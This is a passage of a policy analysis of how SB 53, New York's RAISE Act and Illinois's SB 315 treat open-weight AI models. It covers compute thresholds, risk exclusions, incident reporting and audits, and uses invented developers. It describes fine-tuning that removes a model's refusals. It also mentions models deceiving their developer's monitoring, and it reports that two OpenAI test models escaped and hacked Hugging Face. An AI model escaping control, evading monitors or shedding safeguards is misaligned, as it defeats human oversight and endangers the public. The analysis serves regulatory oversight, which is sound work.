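A developer might break SB 53's rule against misleading statements if its risk report ignores how others can modify the model. Suppose a developer called Larch has a model that refuses 97 of 100 questions about biological weapons, and Larch reports that publishing the weights poses no catastrophic risk. Its engineers know that after an afternoon of fine-tuning, the model answers 70 of the 100 correctly at an expert level. The report would be misleading because the risk from deployment includes what the fine-tuned version can do.

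The law excuses a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that never ran the test might have a defense. But now that OpenAI has published its gpt-oss tests, a large developer could hardly claim it was reasonable to expect refusals to last.

### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

A framework's value for open-weight models depends on how specific it is. Larch could write that it evaluates every model with appropriate methods before deployment. Or it could promise to remove the model's refusals, fine-tune it on specialist data and test it with a browser and a code interpreter before publishing the weights. Either version would probably satisfy the law, but only the detailed one would let the attorney general act if Larch skipped the fine-tuning. Because developers can be penalized for breaking their own frameworks, they have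 a reason to word them vaguely.

Two of the ten required subjects lead developers to give more detail. One is how the developer incorporates national standards and industry best practices. A company that publishes weights would find it awkward to cover this without mentioning NIST's draft AI 800-1, which advises testing with fine-tuning and scaffolds. The other is how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding on a release. For open weights, that review makes little sense unless it considers whether the safeguards still work after fine-tuning.

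Legislators noted in the law's findings that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all reported consistently or in enough detail. Ziosi lists the level of detail as one of the choices California makes as it begins to implement the law, and Brookings asks whether transparency reports will gradually become boilerplate.

A useful commitment might be based on the gpt-oss tests. If OpenAI promised in its framework to do hostile fine-tuning before every open release of a frontier model, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for skipping it. OpenAI could later withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

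### Counting the computing

The 10^26 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

Suppose Larch trains a smaller model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. This is 10% below the threshold, so the model is not a frontier model. Six months later, Larch trains it further with 2 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The new version is a frontier model, so Larch must publish a transparency report when releasing it. A developer therefore cannot avoid the law by splitting training into stages, but the earlier weights remain outside the law and anyone can keep using them.

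The result changes if Alder, the invented company that fine-tunes Larch's models, does the extra training. The two companies' computing still adds up to 1.1 × 10^26, so Alder's version is arguably a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by how much computing "the person has used, or intends to use". Larch used 9 × 10^25 and Alder used 2 × 10^25, both below the threshold, so Alder's version could be a frontier model with no frontier developer.

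An outsider can also modify a model that is already over the threshold. Suppose Alder uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune Larch's larger model, which was trained with 2 × 10^26. The total rises by half a percent, and the altered version is still a frontier model, though Alder itself has used only a hundredth of the threshold amount.

Alder is very probably not a frontier developer. Legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a frontier developer as someone with access to enough computing to reach the threshold. One could argue that Alder inherits Larch's total, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to a count that includes the original run. But that reading would also make a student who fine-tunes Larch's model on a rented processor a frontier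 developer.

| Original training | Later training | Total | Frontier model? | Who reports on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch, 9 × 10^25 | None | 0.9 × 10^26 | No | Nobody |
| Larch, 9 × 10^25 | Larch, 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Larch |
| Larch, 9 × 10^25 | Alder, 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Arguably | Probably nobody |
| Larch, 2 × 10^26 | Alder, 10^24 | 2.01 × 10^26 | Yes | Probably nobody |

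### Reports on modified versions

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Alder is not a frontier developer, so it does not have to report on the altered copy of Larch's model that it deploys. Larch is a frontier developer, but it does not have to report on the copy either, because it does not deploy it.

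If Alder had already trained a frontier model, it would have to report on its version of Larch's model, because the duty does not depend on who trained the original. Otherwise, the law would not apply to Alder until it had used about 10^26 operations itself. SB 1047 would have made Alder responsible at less than a third of that amount.

The law does not define "substantially modified". A large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a model meets that description, but a smaller frontier developer does not have to publish any criteria. Larch might choose to report on a new version only if the version's score on a question-and-answer test rises by ten points. It could then train the model to operate hacking tools and release the result without a new report, because that test would not reveal the change.

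Outsiders modify open models on a very large scale. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Some of these outsiders are sizable businesses. The coding company Cursor used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to help build its agent Composer 2, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

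Most of this work is presumably harmless, and requiring a full report on every derivative would waste effort. But the law also omits lighter duties that would be more useful, such as requiring anyone who distributes a modified frontier model to disclose if they have removed its safeguards.

### Public information as the baseline

Two exclusions from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk have an effect similar to a "marginal risk" test, though SB 53 does not use that term. One covers information that people can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a public source "other than a foundation model". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection connects the definition to advice from the governor's expert group, which recommended asking whether foundation models add risk beyond that of earlier technology such as search engines.

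Under SB 53, an existing open model cannot serve as the baseline for information, because it is a foundation model. Suppose Larch's model, with its refusals removed, can provide 100 pieces of information useful for making a weapon. Websites and textbooks already contain 60 of them in a similar form, older open models provide another 30, and the last 10 are available nowhere else. Larch can exclude only the 60 under SB 53, leaving 40. Under NTIA's comparison with open models already in circulation, it could exclude 90, leaving 10.

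This wording stops the baseline from rising each time someone publishes a slightly better model. SB 53 rules out foundation models of every size as public sources, which makes it stricter than SB 1047, which ruled out only very large ones. NIST's draft includes existing models in the baseline, so a developer that follows both the draft and SB 53 would have to calculate two figures.

The baseline could still rise indirectly. If someone posts an older model's instructions on a website, the website is a source other than a foundation model, so the exclusion, read literally, would apply even though the information came from a model. A specialized program that predicts protein shapes might also count as a public source, since the law defines foundation models as general-purpose.

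SB 1047's test was what an ordinary person could reasonably find, which would have kept developers from citing obscure virology papers that a model had pieced together. SB 53's test is only whether the information is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form", so much depends on how that phrase is read. The committee's analysis contrasts a search engine, which can point to information about dangerous pathogens, with a frontier model, which combines the information and guides the user. This contrast suggests that legislators did not regard scattered papers as similar to finished instructions.

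The exclusion also applies only to information, not to a model's actions, such as breaking into computers on its own. For actions, the test is whether the model would materially contribute to the harm. Larch could argue, as it might have under SB 1047, that attackers would otherwise use an equally capable older model. That argument fits the wording poorly, because a model that carries out an attack contributes to it even if another model could have done the same.

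### Harm in combination with other software

The other exclusion covers harm from a frontier model combined with other software "if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm". This is the law's most direct statement about tools. The exclusion protects Larch when someone attaches its model to software that was already dangerous and the model makes no real difference to the harm.

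Suppose an attack program breaks into 15 of 50 practice computers on its own. If someone adds Larch's model to write the ransom notes and the program still breaks into 15, the model has contributed little or nothing to the break-ins. If someone else lets the model operate the program, read its error messages and choose new targets, and the number rises to 40, the model has clearly contributed. The exclusion does not then protect Larch merely because another person supplied the program.

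The law gives no figure for cases in between, such as a rise from 15 to 18. It also does not require Larch to test the program both with and without the model, but Larch cannot otherwise tell how much the model contributes. NIST similarly advises evaluators to give people in the comparison group the relevant software.

The exclusion logically adds little, since a catastrophic risk already has to involve a material contribution by the developer's work on the model. It is useful mainly as evidence that legislators did not mean to leave out all harm involving other people's tools, because they would not then have needed the condition about material contribution. A developer that publishes weights should therefore assume that the risk includes harm involving foreseeable scaffolds, though it can choose how to test for them.

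### Incidents after the weights are public

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer. The requirement ends when the developer publishes the weights. This limit is sensible, since there is then nothing left to protect, but it means that the law's only provision on preventing others from changing a model's weights does not cover published models.

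Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Open weights fit the four types of incident poorly:

- **Unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of weights, causing death or injury.** A permissive license authorizes modification. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3, for example, lets people modify and fine-tune the model, as Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports.
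- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.** This can include harm from altered copies, but only above the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion.
- **Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury.** It does not cover a criminal who has full control of the model.
- **Deception by a model to get around its own developer's monitoring.** The developer does not monitor copies on other people's machines.

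If someone fine-tunes Larch's model and uses its advice to poison five people, Larch would probably have nothing to report. If Larch's license banned modification for harmful purposes, the same deaths might count as the result of unauthorized modification. A developer with a more permissive license could therefore have fewer incidents to report, even if its model is no safer.

Larch may also never learn that its model was involved. *SB 53 FAQs*, which explains an earlier draft of the bill, states developers would not face penalties for failing to report misuse they could not have known about. Under the final law, the 15-day reporting period similarly starts when the developer discovers the incident. The public can also report incidents, which matters more for open models because a hospital or hosting company may notice harm first. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish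 a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies.

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, a serious event that SB 53's disclosure rules did not cover (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway and later asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also thinks leaving out such an event was a mistake. OpenAI's proposal concerns what happens before release, so it would not add any duty to report harm from modified copies.

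The law's whistleblower rules cover more models than its transparency-report requirement. They protect employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a substantial danger, and their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model. Such an employee at a frontier developer who believes the company's smaller open-weight model is dangerous could therefore warn the attorney general, even if the company owes no transparency report on that model.

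### Which open-weight models the law covers

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed 10^26 operations in February 2025, although Brookings wrote that no existing model had reached that level. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch AI expects about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027. Few leading open-weight models are likely to be among them.

Kimi K3 is the best candidate. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calls it the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Only 104 billion of these are active at a time, which greatly reduces the computing needed for training. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per active parameter for each token of text:

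6 × 104 billion × number of tokens = 10^26

Moonshot would have needed to train Kimi K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. By the same rule, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, used about 16 trillion tokens. Even 50 trillion tokens would put Kimi K3 at about 3 × 10^25 operations. Kimi K3 is therefore likely below the threshold, but this is not certain because the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which the law counts.

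Other Chinese developers also have limited computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The Carnegie Endowment noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models would fall below California's threshold.

The American model gpt-oss-120b is almost certainly below the threshold too, so OpenAI could publish the same model today without an SB 53 transparency report. Even if all of its 117 billion parameters had been active for every token, OpenAI would have needed to train it on about 140 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

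The threshold is becoming a poorer measure of danger as developers get more from the same computing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page reports that the model turns computing into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. Developers can also train a model on text that another model generated. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. SB 53 does not mention the computing used to produce such data, so a developer could train a small model on a frontier model's output without adding the frontier model's computing to the small model's total.

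The revenue threshold leaves another gap. Frontier developers below it still have some duties under SB 53, but they need not assess catastrophic risk and face no civil penalty. Industry groups objected to the threshold and cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model. The governor's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on a company's characteristics. The objection is especially strong for open weights, because what people can do with a published model does not depend on its developer's revenue.

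The law does not exempt foreign companies, so a Chinese developer that passed both thresholds would have the same duties as OpenAI. But collecting a penalty from a company in Beijing with few assets in the United States would be difficult. In practice, the law mainly applies to American companies' closed models, which their developers can still change after release.

### The yearly review

Legislators expected the definitions to become outdated, so the California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the meanings of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider input from the open-source community and aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. The current threshold is hard for outsiders to verify, as the uncertainty about Kimi K3 shows.

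Only the legislature can change SB 53's definitions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update them directly, which would have been faster.

The department could recommend a lower threshold for developers who publish weights, or a rule for outsiders who greatly increase a model's capabilities. Either change is less likely because the department is instructed to keep the definitions focused on the frontier and on well-resourced companies. The required review also does not cover the definitions of deployment and catastrophic risk, so whether a developer must consider modified copies will remain a matter of interpretation unless a court rules on it or legislators address it themselves.

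## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have required large developers to test whether modifying their models could make them more dangerous. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced almost all of the act with a text close to California's SB 53 and dropped the testing requirement. Illinois adopted much the same text in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit.

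### The testing clause in the first version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, applied to any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Before deploying a frontier model, the company had to write, publish and implement a "safety and security protocol".

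The protocol had to describe in detail how the company would test for an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a serious crime that a model committed with no meaningful human intervention.

The tests also had to cover several ways in which the risk could increase. Four of them matter most for open weights:

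| Wording in the bill | What it would mean for a published model |
|---|---|
| "be modified" | Removing refusals, or fine-tuning on specialist data |
| "be combined with other software" | Adding a scaffold, a browser or hacking tools |
| "be executed with increased computational resources" | Letting the model reason for longer or make more attempts |
| "be used to create another frontier model" | Using its answers to train a new model |

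The clause itself required only a description of a testing procedure, but the company also had to implement the protocol before deployment. The company therefore had to include a test for modification in its protocol, and it would have broken the law by skipping that test.

New York's RAISE bill did not specify how much fine-tuning to try or which tools to add. The version that the New York State Senate printed in March 2025 required enough detail for an outsider to easily tell whether the company had followed its protocol, but legislators left that requirement out of the version they passed.

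Larch, the invented developer, might therefore have run one short fine-tuning session and stopped. Two other provisions would have made this risky. Larch had to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, so a court could have seen how little it had tried. It also could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Deployment included making a model available to others for modification, so the ban covered publishing weights. Suppose Larch's model refuses nearly every question about biological weapons, but after an afternoon of fine-tuning it answers 70 out of 100 at an expert level. Under the first version, Larch would have found it hard to defend publishing the weights. Larch would also have needed "appropriate safeguards", and refusals that anyone can remove in an afternoon would be hard to count as appropriate.

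### Harm caused by someone else

The bill limited a developer's responsibility for what other people did. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted as the result of the developer's activities only under three conditions:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
2. The other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
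3. The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

If a gang removed the refusals from Larch's model and used it to make a weapon, Larch could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the removal. It could argue that weapon-making was a possible but not a probable consequence of publishing the weights, and that no design would have stopped the gang because fine-tuning defeats current safeguards. The attorney general would reply that Larch could have kept the weights private, and a court would have had to decide whether that counts as a security measure.

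The first condition would also have introduced a baseline of what was already available, even though the bill, unlike SB 53, did not exclude public information. If the gang could have done the same with an older open model, Larch could have argued that its own model was not a substantial factor. Each release would then have given the next developer a better defense, which is the same difficulty that NTIA's comparison with existing open models raises.

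### Smaller models trained on larger ones

The first version of the RAISE Act also counted a model made by knowledge distillation as a frontier model if the computing used to train it cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model, or its answers, to train a smaller model with similar abilities.

This could have mattered a lot for open weights, because a company may keep its largest model closed and publish a smaller one. Suppose Larch trains a large closed model, spends $8 million training a small one on the large model's answers, and publishes the small one. At the 2024 price of roughly $100 million for 10^26 operations, $8 million pays for about 8 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the usual threshold. Larch would still have had to test the small model for modification, and could not have published it if the risk was unreasonable.

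Larch could have argued that its small model fell outside the definition because it was not similar enough in ability to the large one. If Alder, the invented company that builds on Larch's models, did the distilling, it would have had no duties unless it had also spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. But the law would have required Larch to address in its protocol whether others could use its model to create another frontier model, so Larch would at least have had to consider Alder's project before publishing the weights.

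### How the amendment came about

According to Ha (2025), the technology industry lobbied against the RAISE Act after it passed, and Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes to scale it back. She eventually signed the original bill, and lawmakers agreed to make her changes the following year. The law firm Davis Polk describes the amendment as a condition of her approval.

Hochul gave two reasons. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She also wanted New York's rules to match California's. In a statement quoted in GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, she said the law created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind.

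The first objection was a fair criticism of the testing clause. Someone can modify almost any capable model in a way that increases the risk, so a developer needs to know how much modification to try and how large an increase matters. Legislators could have answered the objection by requiring a few specific tests, such as running the model with its refusals removed and with a browser and code interpreter added. Instead, they adopted text that does not mention testing modified models.

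Uniformity is a better argument for the deletion, since a company can write one framework for both states, but it is only a partial explanation. A developer could have run an extra test for New York without violating California's law, and New York kept several requirements that California lacks.

The best argument for keeping the clause, which also applied to SB 1047, is that only the original developer can test altered versions before release. After SB 1047 was vetoed, the New York clause was the only requirement of this kind in the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law, and the loss of the clause fits that pattern.

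According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the first version of the RAISE Act would take effect on March 19, 2026. The amendment, which Hochul signed on March 27, moved that date to January 1, 2027. For the eight days in between, New York may have formally required tests of modified models.

### What the amendment changed

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed and replaced the whole article that the first version had added to state law. The new article takes its main definitions, its list of topics for a safety framework and its transparency reports from SB 53.

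| Subject | Signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, and some distilled models | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the most duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Tests of modified models | The protocol must describe them | Not mentioned |
| Tests with other software | The protocol must describe them | Not mentioned |
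| Release at unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat | No such requirement |
| Information already public | No exclusion | Excluded, unless the source is a foundation model |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Larch could now publish the weights of the example model that answers 70 dangerous questions after fine-tuning, but it would have to follow its own framework, publish a report and avoid misleading statements about the risk. If the framework covered only the released version, Larch would not have to run the fine-tuning test.

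Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, told Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the protocol and the framework are similar in concept, and that the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and reducing risk. This is true of the general process, since a framework must explain the developer's risk thresholds and how it reviews safeguards before a release. For open weights, though, the most useful part of the protocol was its wording about modification and other software, which is missing from the framework.

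The change from computing costs to revenue reduces the duties of some companies that spend heavily on training. A start-up that has spent $300 million on training frontier models but has only $50 million in revenue would have had all the duties of a large developer under the first version. Under the amended act, as under SB 53, it does not have to assess catastrophic risk and faces no penalty from the attorney general.

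The amendment also narrowed what developers must report as incidents. The first version required a developer to report a critical failure of controls "limiting the ability to modify a frontier model" if the failure clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. Suppose Larch trains its model to resist fine-tuning, and a month after release a hobbyist posts a method that defeats this protection in an hour. Under the first version, Larch would probably have had to report it. The amended act uses California's list of incidents, so Larch would have nothing to report unless someone died or was injured, or a catastrophic risk had materialized, and the state would get no early warning that the safeguards on published weights had failed.

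The amendment improved the baseline by adopting SB 53's exclusion, under which an older open model does not count as a public source of information.

### How New York still differs from California

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls California's and New York's frameworks and transparency reports identical. Their wording differs in one small way, since California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A framework that promises only "appropriate evaluations" before a release might therefore satisfy California's requirement but not New York's.

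The larger differences are in administration. New York's act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers. The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, previously ran compliance at an AI security company.

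Developers must report critical safety incidents to this office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The period begins when a developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has happened. A shorter deadline helps little with open weights, because the developer may never hear that someone used an altered copy to cause harm.

A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement with the office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day. The statement does not have to list the developer's models or indicate whether their weights have been published.

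The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A company with a closed model could try to avoid the law by blocking customers in New York, but this would not work for a company that publishes weights, since anyone in the state can download the files and run them.

New York exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium. A New York university that trained a frontier model for research could therefore publish the weights without a transparency report. The exemption matters little to the many researchers who only fine-tune other people's models, because they do not use enough computing power to count as frontier developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the act as not covering companies that only use, host or build applications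 on other developers' models.

New York's attorney general enforces most of the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Letitia James announced an enforcement team on November 17. By then the office had opened registration, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the federal government may challenge both the RAISE Act and California's law in court.

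### Whether the New York office could require tests

New York's RAISE Act lets the new office make rules, whereas California's legislature has to change SB 53 itself. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this difference among the most important between the two laws. Under the last section of the new article, the office may adopt rules to implement the act "as needed" and consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The New York State Assembly's companion bill, *A. 9449*, contains the same text.

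The office could probably require developers to disclose whether they tested modified versions, because the act expressly allows it to consider requirements to publish information. For example, a rule might require Larch to state in its transparency report whether it removed the model's refusals before testing, how much computing it used for fine-tuning, which tools it connected and how the scores changed. Larch could comply by reporting that it had done none of these things, but few companies would want to publish that while claiming that their open-weight model is safe.

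A rule that made Larch run the tests would be harder to defend. The act's examples of extra requirements are all about sharing information, and legislators had just repealed a clause that required such tests. A court might well decide that the office cannot restore that requirement by regulation. Supporters could argue that the rule would only fill in an existing duty, because the act already requires a developer to explain in detail how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and that nobody can judge this for published weights without testing altered copies.

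The office could get the same information in two less obvious ways. It decides the form of the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office", so it could use the form to ask which models have open weights and how the developer tested them. It could also define "substantially modified" so that a developer who gives its own open model new hacking capabilities has to publish a new report.

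The office's public plans have been more general. It will produce yearly reports on the safety of frontier models, beginning in 2028, and can recommend changes to the act. Spangler reported in September that Hochul has also said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch". Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, a kill switch would not reach copies on other people's machines.

New York may also produce its own evidence at a planned state center for independent testing of frontier systems, described in Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026), the center's researchers will examine whether people can manipulate AI systems and whether the systems can produce dangerous results. Open-weight models would be well suited to this work because staff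 could download one, fine-tune it and add tools without asking the developer. If they tested a model only after its release, the results could guide other developers and warn the public, but it would be too late to withhold the weights.

### Illinois's version

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The Daily Herald quotes him saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to use the same basic template.

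The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same computing and revenue thresholds as the California and New York laws. It defines catastrophic risk the same way, with the same exclusions for public information and for harm a model causes in combination with other software. The word "modification" again appears in the definition of deployment, and no provision requires a developer to test an altered model.

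Illinois defines deployment slightly differently from California and New York, in a way that could affect open weights. All three states exclude sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it. Illinois adds "researching", which lets a developer send weights to a university laboratory without publishing a transparency report. A developer might argue that the exception also covers weights posted for anyone to download under a research-only license. That argument should fail if the developer knows that most people will use the model for other things, but the California and New York laws leave less room for it.

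Illinois also defines a frontier developer more loosely, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". California and New York refer to the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". If Larch's and Alder's training exceeds the threshold only when combined, probably neither company is a frontier developer in California or New York. Alder's status is slightly less certain in Illinois, because the technical specifications count the original training as well as later fine-tuning. It is still more likely that a company must use more than 10^26 operations itself to meet the Illinois definition.

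A few other provisions of SB 315 are new. Large developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would help researchers compare how different companies tested their models. Illinois also encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the computing threshold. This voluntary reporting is one of the few provisions in the three laws that could apply to a model the size of gpt-oss. As in New York, developers have 72 hours to report an incident involving a frontier model. They must also file a disclosure statement every year. The state's emergency management agency administers the act, which does not give it a general power to make rules like the one in New York.

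Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a safety framework and to undergo audits start a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the delay gives developers time to combine their work for the three states.

### The yearly audit

From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

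The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid copying, and restrict note-taking.

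The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has materially deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

The audit's usefulness for open weights depends on what the developer has promised. The table shows four cases in which Larch publishes a frontier model's weights:

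| Larch's framework | What Larch did | What the auditor could report |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on fine-tuning and tools | Tested only the version it published | Probably no deviation |
| Silent on fine-tuning and tools | Found a serious danger after fine-tuning, then reported no catastrophic risk | A misleading statement |
| Promises "appropriate" tests of modified versions | Ran one short fine-tuning session | Perhaps a weakness, but hardly a clear deviation |
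| Promises to remove refusals and test with a browser and a code interpreter | Left out the code interpreter | A deviation, if it was material |

In the first case, the auditor has little basis for criticism. Only one of the ten subjects that a framework must cover mentions modification by outsiders, and it concerns the security of unreleased weights. Larch can therefore cover all ten without discussing changes to published weights. The auditor could still ask how Larch took account of NIST's advice to test with fine-tuning and scaffolds, since a framework must address national standards and best practices. If the minutes of Larch's pre-release safeguard review show that nobody asked whether the refusals would survive fine-tuning, the auditor could criticize Larch's internal controls. But that criticism would concern the quality of the review, and Larch could reply that it had followed the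 process it described.

The audit is most valuable in the second case, because an outsider reading Larch's transparency report has no way to know about the private test. The auditor can ask for test logs and compare them with the published summary. Larch could not rely on the framework's silence as a defense, because the section the auditor checks bans misleading statements.

The auditor could also check how Larch treats its own modifications. Every framework must include criteria for when a changed model needs a new transparency report. If Larch fine-tuned its published model to operate hacking tools and released the new weights without a report, the auditor can compare that decision with Larch's criteria. The audit does not cover changes Alder makes to Larch's model.

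The act does not require the auditor to test the model. Because the weights are open, an auditor could download the model and remove its refusals. The result would bear on compliance only if it showed that Larch had made a misleading public statement, and Larch could defend itself by proving that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. An auditor paid to check compliance may therefore see no reason to run such a test.

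State officials may see less than the auditor does. Larch must send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency, and the copy they can request is also redacted, although another part of the act implies that they may hold an unredacted one. Larch could reasonably remove the details of how it fine-tuned a model on weapons data. If it also removed the fact that it did this, officials could not tell whether anyone had tested an altered copy of the model.

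The audit also comes too late to prevent a release. Suppose Larch promises in its framework to test a fine-tuned version of every model, but skips the test for one model and publishes its weights in February 2028. If the auditor discovers this in December, Larch may have to pay a penalty and will probably run the test next time, but people will have had the weights for ten months.
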